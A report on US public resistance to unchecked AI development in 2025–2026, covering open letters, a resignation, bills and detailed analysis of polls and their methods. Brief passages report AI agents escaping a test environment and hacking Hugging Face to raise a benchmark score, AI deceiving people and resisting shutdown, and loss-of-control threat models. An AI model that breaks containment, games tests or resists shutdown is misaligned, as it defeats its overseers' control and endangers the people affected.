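# Public resistance to unchecked AI development in 2025 and 2026: opinion on superintelligence, organised opposition and news coverage

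## Background: superintelligence, opinion polls and the events of 2023 to 2026

Public resistance to unchecked AI development is opposition to letting companies build ever more capable artificial intelligence without outside limits. It comes from ordinary people, campaigners, politicians and some of the industry's own staff, and in 2025 and 2026 it grew most visibly in the United States. Some supporters want a ban on AI that would far exceed human ability. Others want a pause or freeze on development until a stated condition is met, and many would settle for binding safety rules while companies keep building. Opponents think rapid progress is worth its risks, or that slowing down would let China take the lead.

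### Superintelligence, human-level AI and existential risk

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI in the industry, matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for either. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival.

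That same month, on 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, including a spam filter. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on departments' websites, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". People polled from that autumn onwards may therefore take "superintelligence" to mean existing AI, such as the chatbot on their phone, so pollsters have more reason than before to define the word in their questions.

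Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. The usual argument starts with companies using AI to do AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build the next one faster, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If progress becomes fast enough, people can no longer check whether new systems are aligned, meaning that their goals and behaviour match what their developers intended. A capable enough misaligned system could then act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop, which is called "loss of control". Extinction might result from the system's efforts to stop humans from building competitors to it, or be a side effect of its pursuing goals that do not include human survival.

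Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction, describes experts as split between those who say 2 to 20 percent and those who say 90 percent or more. These figures are best read as personal judgements, since there is no record of past cases to base them on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea of a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models. Much of the dispute is about whether careful developers can keep the risk small or whether competition will leave them no time to be careful.

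The companies in question develop frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time. Meta named Meta Superintelligence Labs after its goal, and The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* lists xAI and OpenAI as Meta's competitors. OpenAI has made an "automated AI researcher" one of its main goals, as Gizmodo reported, and in September 2026 it said it had reached an earlier milestone, an "automated research intern". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind compete at the same level. Some of the people building these systems are uneasy about where this leads. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

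### Opinion, organised action and political pressure

"Resistance" covers opinion, organised action and political pressure, which each need separate evidence. An opinion is what someone tells a pollster, which takes a few seconds. Organised action takes more effort, such as signing an open letter, joining a march or turning up at a hearing to oppose a data centre. Political pressure means trying to make a government or company change course through votes, bills, lobbying or public demands. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) is an example of political pressure. In it, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent reports of misbehaving AI agents a "warning shot".

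Someone may tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal, yet never sign a petition or write to a representative, and base their vote on grocery prices. A large majority in a poll is therefore not evidence of a large movement. A small, well-placed group can also press hard on a question that most voters rarely think about.

A probability sample is a group of people the pollster picks at random from the population, which makes it possible to calculate the sampling error. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, and the pollster weights their answers so that the group resembles the population. The margin of error is the range within which random sampling alone would usually move a result. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and an answer near 50 percent, it is about three percentage points either way. It does not account for the effect of a leading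 question or of a panel that attracts unusual people.

### From the open letters of 2023 to a delayed training run

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No pause followed. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru criticised the letter for emphasising a science-fiction scenario over harms that AI was already causing, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI extinction, thought six months was far too short.

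On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, released that year's second letter, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same order. It contained no demand, which probably helps explain who signed it. TIME reported that the signers included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI. Sceptics pointed out, then and again in 2026, that some of the signers were still funding the research they warned about, and that AI companies gain when the public believes their products are immensely powerful.

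In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. It also called for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause, the first frontier company to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security incident that he had felt "viscerally".

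One week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing progress across the whole frontier. They did not ask anyone to slow down or pause at that moment, although newspapers summarised the statement as a call to slow AI down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they "don't want a pause".

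The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signers on the first day. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and found 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. By 2 August the count had reached 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Willison. Company leaders also backed the statement. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

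The signatories made up about 4 percent of some 26,000 employees at three companies, according to a rough calculation by Andrew Trask that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask divided the signatures at each company by the number of employees LinkedIn showed, which gave 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. Thezvi judged that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers. A petition counts only the people who agreed to sign it, so 4 percent is a minimum estimate of support. The other 96 percent includes people who disagreed, were wary of signing or never saw the text.

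Critics objected immediately. The bluntest was Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answered that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals without reducing the danger. That is reasonable, but it does not fully answer Sinofsky's point. Some of the signers set the pace of development themselves, and OpenAI had paused part of its model development after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for anyone else. Companies can evidently slow down alone for a while, but it is unclear how long they could keep doing so while others pressed on.

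Other critics accused established companies of protecting their market position, arguing that rules written around today's leaders would keep newcomers out. The Next Web treats this as "a charge, not a proven motive", which seems right. Some evidence is also hard to reconcile with it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and a critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported in September. A company that wanted regulation to keep out smaller rivals might be expected to welcome such audits. Bores himself suspects instead that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite.

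The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had called for an international effort for that reason, but did not say how to get Beijing to join. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed the letter's whole direction, though his own chief scientist had signed it. According to Semafor, he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Soares, by contrast, complained that the text was too soft. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes. Even thezvi, who admired the letter, granted that its vagueness was deliberate and that a franker text would have drawn fewer names.

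Politicians took up the letter anyway. On 4 August, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed it in *STATEMENT* and also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which is more than the signers had requested.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and denied in advance that this was a marketing stunt. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Hubinger, stayed in his job and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont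 responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's view, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not.

Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the following weekend. He wrote that the pause idea of 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing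 did not mean halting training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making the risks worse, but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself, least of all on the advice of the man whose company was winning the race.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that contain a trained model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that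 six weeks was a substantial concession because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also reported that weeks earlier the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed far enough by January.

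## How many Americans want superintelligence stopped, slowed or allowed

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want more caution than a six-week delay at one company, but how much more depends on the choices the pollster offers. In the most detailed survey on the subject, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute summarised the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It published its Statement on Superintelligence the same month, so it had a stake in the outcome. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives fuller figures, which in one or two places are less dramatic than the summary.

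### The 2025 survey on expert-level and superhuman AI

Respondents first read a description of each technology. Expert-level AI, which is close to what the industry calls AGI, meant systems that pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The examples included running a research project from start to finish, diagnosing patients as well as a specialist and carrying out a company's business plan over several years. Superhuman AI, the survey's term for superintelligence, meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including designing even better AI.

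Both descriptions ended with a balanced sentence on the great benefits proponents expect and the serious risks critics warn of. But the description of superhuman AI also included the claim that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and it did not mention researchers who expect a slower transition. This may have made some respondents more cautious.

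The central question was how, if at all, each technology should be developed. Two of the options were that nobody should ever develop it, and that developers should proceed only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette called people who chose either option "not bought in". For superhuman AI, they made up 64 percent of respondents. Thirty percent of respondents chose "never", which leaves about 34 percent for the conditional option. For expert-level AI, 17 percent chose "never" and 40 percent wanted a halt until developers had shown it to be safe and controllable.

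Slightly more than half of the 64 percent would accept superhuman AI once it is safe, so the figure does not show majority support for a permanent ban. That condition is hard to meet. Hubinger, one of Anthropic's alignment science leads, admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. As long as that is true of the leading developers, a policy of waiting until superintelligence is safe has the same effect as a permanent ban.

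The share of people content with the present course is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute puts support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" at 5 percent, but that counts only those who wanted companies to build the technology as quickly as possible. Respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which also describes much of what companies do now. Counting both answers gives 16 percent for superhuman AI and 17 percent for expert-level AI. (Bryson Gillette's summary says "just under 1-in-10" for expert-level AI, but its detailed breakdown has no knowledge group below 16 percent, so the higher figure must be right.) Around one in six is a fairer estimate than one in twenty, though still a small minority. A further 16 percent gave answers about superhuman AI that the firm classed as ambiguous.

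In another set of questions, respondents said whether they supported or opposed each of several approaches. Seventy-three percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Only 12 percent opposed strong regulation. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Respondents could support more than one approach. Regulation "like software" was more popular than the pause, so more than a quarter of respondents must have supported both, although the two are hard to combine. These answers are better evidence of a general wish for caution than of a considered choice between policies.

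Most respondents also saw good reasons to build superhuman AI. Two-thirds said solving major scientific challenges was a good reason, and 59 percent said the same of competing with other countries, the argument Treasury secretary Bessent used against a pause. Majorities of nearly the same size accepted reasons against building it, such as the danger that the systems become impossible to control. Many of the people who reject the current course evidently think the technology could have benefits.

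Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about the abilities of current AI. Among high scorers, 72 percent did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. This gap may not mean that understanding AI makes people more cautious, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown. A high score therefore partly measures whether someone has absorbed alarming news about AI. In contrast to the high scorers, 46 percent of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 52 percent of respondents who work in AI or machine learning. They may support it because they know more about AI or because they have more to gain from it.

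Most respondents (67 percent) expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 23 percent thought that governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. At least 31 percent of the sample must therefore have both rejected its development under current conditions and expected it to happen. Even more respondents (75 percent) expected someone to develop expert-level AI. About half expected companies to develop it with minimal safeguards, and this was also the most common expectation for superhuman AI. Such fatalism may be one reason why so few people campaign on the issue despite large majorities in polls, though the survey did not test that.

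Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the population. The sample's one weakness is that the firm describes everyone in it as randomly selected without explaining how people joined the panel. The reported margin of error of 2.2 points is the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000 and does not account for the weighting. The real uncertainty is probably larger, though not nearly large enough to turn 64 percent into a minority.

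### Opposition to superintelligence in September 2026

Bryson Gillette returned to the subject a year later, at the end of September 2026, with a survey of 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. Mousicos names no outside client, and the firm published the results on its own website, so the firm may have paid for the survey itself.

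The 2025 and 2026 questions are too different to show that opposition almost doubled from the 30 percent who chose "never" in 2025. In 2025, people who wanted proof of safety first could choose that answer. If the 2026 question offered only support or opposition, many people with that view would have said they were opposed, because companies are building now and the proof does not exist. The 2026 question was also about companies, and some voters may object more to who is building the technology than to the technology itself. In 2025, respondents preferred international scientific organisations and government regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, and technology companies came fourth. The 2026 poll also covered registered voters, while the 2025 poll covered all adults.

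Support was higher still for a bill in Congress. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Senator Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, and that even among Republicans 63 percent were in favour. The firm released its results the day after Coxon resigned, so the resignation can hardly explain them.

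The poll question combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. The bill also targets AI that Common Dreams describes as able to surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut it down, and few people would defend building that. The poll is good evidence that the word "ban" does not put most voters off, but it cannot show how many would choose a ban over a milder measure.

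### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, American adults chose between four statements about what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent thought they should slow down. The remaining 23 percent picked one of the other two statements or gave no answer.

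More than three-quarters wanted companies to stop or slow down, but fewer than a third wanted them to stop. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Its respondents were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs, which fits with people wanting the technology to arrive later rather than never.

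Support for an immediate pause was 64 percent in 2025, but only 30 percent favoured a stop in 2026. The different answer options are a better explanation for this gap than a softening of opinion, which is unlikely after a year of escaped agents and resignations. Someone who would prefer a slowdown can still say yes to a pause when the question is only about a pause. The two questions also covered different systems. The 2025 pause applied to "advanced AI", in a survey that had just described machines outperforming every human expert, while "powerful AI systems" in the 2026 question could include products that people already use at work.

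Most other polls ask whether AI is moving too fast, which is easier to answer than what companies should do. The best recent sample comes from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability-based panel online and by phone between 24 and 28 September 2026. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 points, wider than the one Bryson Gillette gave for a slightly smaller sample. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of about 2.1 points, so AP-NORC evidently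 allowed for its weighting and sample design.

AP-NORC finished interviewing the day before President Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, so the order cannot have confused its respondents, but they were judging AI as a whole. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own to self-driving trucks. People with concerns like his may say "too fast" without having any view on superintelligence.

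Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast before the events of the summer. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held this view, while 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it was too slow and 16 percent were not sure. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March and found that 57 percent thought the pace was too fast and 26 percent thought it was right. The highest figure, 71 percent, came from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, reported by Çelebi (2026) in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*. That series uses an opt-in panel of adult citizens, according to YouGov (2026).

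The pollsters drew their samples differently and did not treat undecided people alike, so these numbers do not reliably show a rise and fall over the year. Leaving out the 16 percent who told Pew Research Center that they were not sure raises its share for "too fast" from 63 to 75 percent, while almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was undecided. Few people in any of the four polls want faster development. Their share is between 2 and 8 percent in the three polls that break down the rest of the answers.

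Mentioning competition with China seems to make little difference to how many Americans prefer rapid AI development. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to manage potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose speed, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The 2025 Axios Harris poll found a similar split without mentioning China, with 77 percent for getting AI right even if progress is slower and 23 percent for rapid advance despite mistakes, as The Daily Beast reported in *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In Washington, competition with China is the main argument against slowing down, but on this evidence it persuades few voters who did not already favour speed.

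### Safety standards

Independent safety standards are more popular than any kind of halt. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet such standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. Separately, 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The 86 percent figure is more useful because "guardrails" can mean almost anything and that question included no trade-off.

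Almost all Americans want rules for AI, but they disagree about who should write them. Gallup found that 97 percent want AI safety and security to be subject to rules and regulations. Only 54 percent said the government should write them, and 53 percent said companies should agree on a shared set (respondents could evidently choose both). Another option, letting each company write its own, had 16 percent support.

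Other questions that mention government or strict regulation get similar results. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (Rutgers, 2026) found in August 2026 that 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In *Instead of Listening to Americans*, the campaign group Demand Progress reported a poll in which 57 percent wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if that slowed progress, and 79 percent wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. The word "independent" may explain the gap between these results and Quinnipiac's 86 percent. People who distrust both companies and government can still support an outside examiner, and 72 percent told Gallup that independent experts should run the safety tests.

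### Which position has a majority

The table groups the main results by what respondents were judging. "Too fast" appears under slowdown, although it is an opinion about the current pace and not strictly a demand to slow down.

| Position | What respondents judged | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI (one of several options) | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 30% |
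| Ban | Companies building superintelligent AI | Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 58% oppose |
| Ban and pause | Permanent ban on superintelligence together with a temporary pause on advanced AI | Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Conditional halt | Superhuman AI only after developers confirm control and safety (one of several options) | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | about 34%; 64% with "never" |
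| Conditional halt | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% support |
| Conditional halt | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| Slowdown | AI companies should slow down (one of four options) | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 47%; 77% with "stop" |
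| Slowdown | Slow, heavily regulated development | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 73% support |
| Slowdown | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | 64% |
| Slowdown | AI is progressing too quickly | Economist/YouGov, May 2026, in Çelebi | 71% |
| Standards | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% support, 9% oppose |

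Most Americans support standards and some form of slowdown, however pollsters ask. Most also support a conditional halt to superhuman AI, if the count includes people who think it should never be built, and to advanced AI when the only choices are yes and no. The halt loses its majority when respondents can choose "slow down" instead. A permanent ban has majority support only when the question combines it with a pause, or when the question has no suitable option for people who would accept superintelligence under strict conditions.

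When answers are ranked from strictest to most permissive, the middle respondent in the 2025 survey would allow superhuman AI only after developers had confirmed that it was safe. The middle respondent in the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted companies to slow down. Americans seem to be stricter about superintelligence than about AI in general, which is reasonable given how the pollsters described superintelligence.

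On AI in general, Sanders's pause goes further than the typical American would choose from a full list of options, even though most voters approve of his bill when they hear it described. Amodei's proposal to pace development without halting it is closer to the middle of public opinion, at least on speed. President Trump is further from the middle. Fortune noted that he has pushed back against slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and at most 23 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents could have agreed with him.

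## How samples and question wording change the answer

Pollsters have to decide whom to contact, what to ask, which answers to offer and how much weight to give each reply. Competent pollsters make these decisions differently, and the published margin of error covers only a small part of what can go wrong.

### Reaching people and weighting their replies

A probability sample is drawn at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. In December 2025, pollsters for Fox News (2025) took telephone numbers at random from a national file of registered voters, and 1,001 people answered by phone or through a link in a text message. Many people ignore such calls and messages, so even a random draw will give an inaccurate result if those who reply think differently about AI from those who don't.

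Opt-in panels consist of volunteers rather than people drawn at random from a list of the population. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates oversight of AI, found the 1,007 likely voters for its June 2026 poll through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for online panels. *Opt-in Online Research*, by the pollster Langer (2026), reports that such marketplaces list hundreds of panels with no visible details of how any of them recruits its members. It also describes routers, which direct each volunteer to one survey or another. If a router sends everyone who drinks beer to a survey about beer, a later political survey will contain no beer drinkers. Similarly, a survey about chatbots could take the heaviest chatbot users out of an AI poll without the pollster knowing.

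Some people who volunteer for online polls only want the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center test in which 10 percent of 11,114 opt-in respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Seven percent answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent of people in randomly recruited panels in a similar Pew study published in 2023. Dropping everyone who claimed something practically impossible cut the opt-in share to 1 percent, but 7 percent of the remaining respondents still gave irrelevant or nonsensical written answers, down from 12 percent. The AI Policy Institute kept people who failed its attention checks but gave them less weight, which is at best a partial remedy.

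Bogus replies usually shift a result by a few percentage points. YouGov has admitted that this happened in a 2024 survey on churchgoing, when some of its filters were not running. The error can be much larger among young adults, because insincere respondents often pretend to be under 30. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its random panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

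Pollsters weight replies so that the sample matches the population on known features. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), there were 55 Hispanic respondents and 185 Black respondents, and each group made up 11 percent of the sample after weighting. The average Hispanic respondent counted as about two people and the average Black respondent as about 0.6. Nearly one in five respondents had not voted in 2024 or were unsure whether they had, and weighting reduced their share to about one in twenty. Few pollsters publish their weights. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland did so for an AI survey, in which the respondent with the largest weight counted 18 times as much as the one with the smallest.

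Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster chooses. The AI Policy Institute used gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics. If so, opt-in polls probably understate resistance to AI, but data from such a poll alone can't confirm this. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, warns that these corrections require strong assumptions about who takes part.

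### The margin of error

The margin of error measures the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. About 95 in 100 random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The margin is largest when p is 0.5, so pollsters normally report that value. Because n is under the root, halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

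A simple random sample of 1,007 people, the number the AI Policy Institute polled, would have a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,007)). The institute reports 4.2 points because weighting makes the result depend more heavily on some people than on others. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, about 1.85 before rounding. Dividing 1,007 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 545, so the poll is as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

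Pollsters such as Change Research (2025) calculate the effective sample using an approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish. They add up the weights, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared weights. If 50 people count 1.6 times each and another 50 count 0.4 times each, the 100 replies give an effective sample of about 74.

Results for small groups are much less certain. The institute reports that 50 percent of voters under 35 prefer required government review of AI models to voluntary review. It surveyed only 215 people of that age, so the margin of error is about nine points, assuming the same design effect.

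A published margin of error can be small because the pollster left out the effect of weighting. The margin in Demand Progress's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) is 2.19 points, exactly what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,000 people. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a margin of 4.7 points for 1,004 likely voters, which implies a design effect of about 2.3. That margin is larger than the AI Policy Institute's and more than twice Demand Progress's, but part of the difference is that the pollster reported the uncertainty more fully.

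The margin-of-error formula assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection, which is not true of opt-in panels. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), published by AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, states that the margin does not apply to opt-in surveys. Since 2015, AAPOR has let its members publish a precision figure for these surveys if they describe the statistical model behind it (AAPOR, 2016). The AI Policy Institute lists its weighting targets but does not describe a model.

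The survey's 4.2-point margin of error is best read as a rough estimate of how much the results would vary if the institute repeated the same procedure with the same kind of panel. It does not include errors from who joins panels, bogus replies or question wording. The institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the two could share the same bias.

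### The AI Policy Institute poll of June 2026

The institute interviewed its respondents on 10 and 11 June. The table gives its main results on oversight and any argument against oversight that the question included. The wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Choice | Result | Not sure | Argument against oversight in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 14% | None |
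| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66–21 | 13% | None |
| A ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 19% | None |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65–22 | 14% | None |
| Safety review or a focus on AI opportunity | 69–19 | 12% | US companies should innovate quickly and stay ahead |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68–20 | 12% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62–24 | 14% | Companies understand the technology best |
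| Support or oppose a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71–13 | 16% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| Support or oppose a formal review process | 65–19 | 15% | Red tape, slower innovation, government control of products |
| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59–23 | 18% | Government influence over companies, slower development |
| Support or oppose shared international standards | 55–26 | 19% | Foreign influence, and China carrying on without restrictions |

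The temporary ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research has proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent of respondents chose the ban, but only 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory standards, although the institute described the ban in almost the same words both times. Support for a ban on new data centres in the respondent's community also depended on the alternative. It was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38 percent when they came with safety rules and help for workers.

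The poll's most useful finding is the 42-point swing from changing only the alternative. Many voters who choose a ban evidently do so to avoid having no rules. Question wording has weaker effects in random samples than in opt-in panels, according to research that Langer cites, so the swing might be somewhat smaller in a random sample.

The AI Policy Institute writes in its main report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), that most policy questions were forced choices that set each option "against its strongest objection". The questionnaire does not support this for the best-known results. In the 78–8 question, respondents read that standards would prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control, but nothing about cost or delay. The "no regulation" option would leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users and none with the companies, which hardly anyone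 would find appealing. Question order also mattered. The first AI question concerned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and respondents had considered three statements about keeping AI under control before they reached the 78–8 question.

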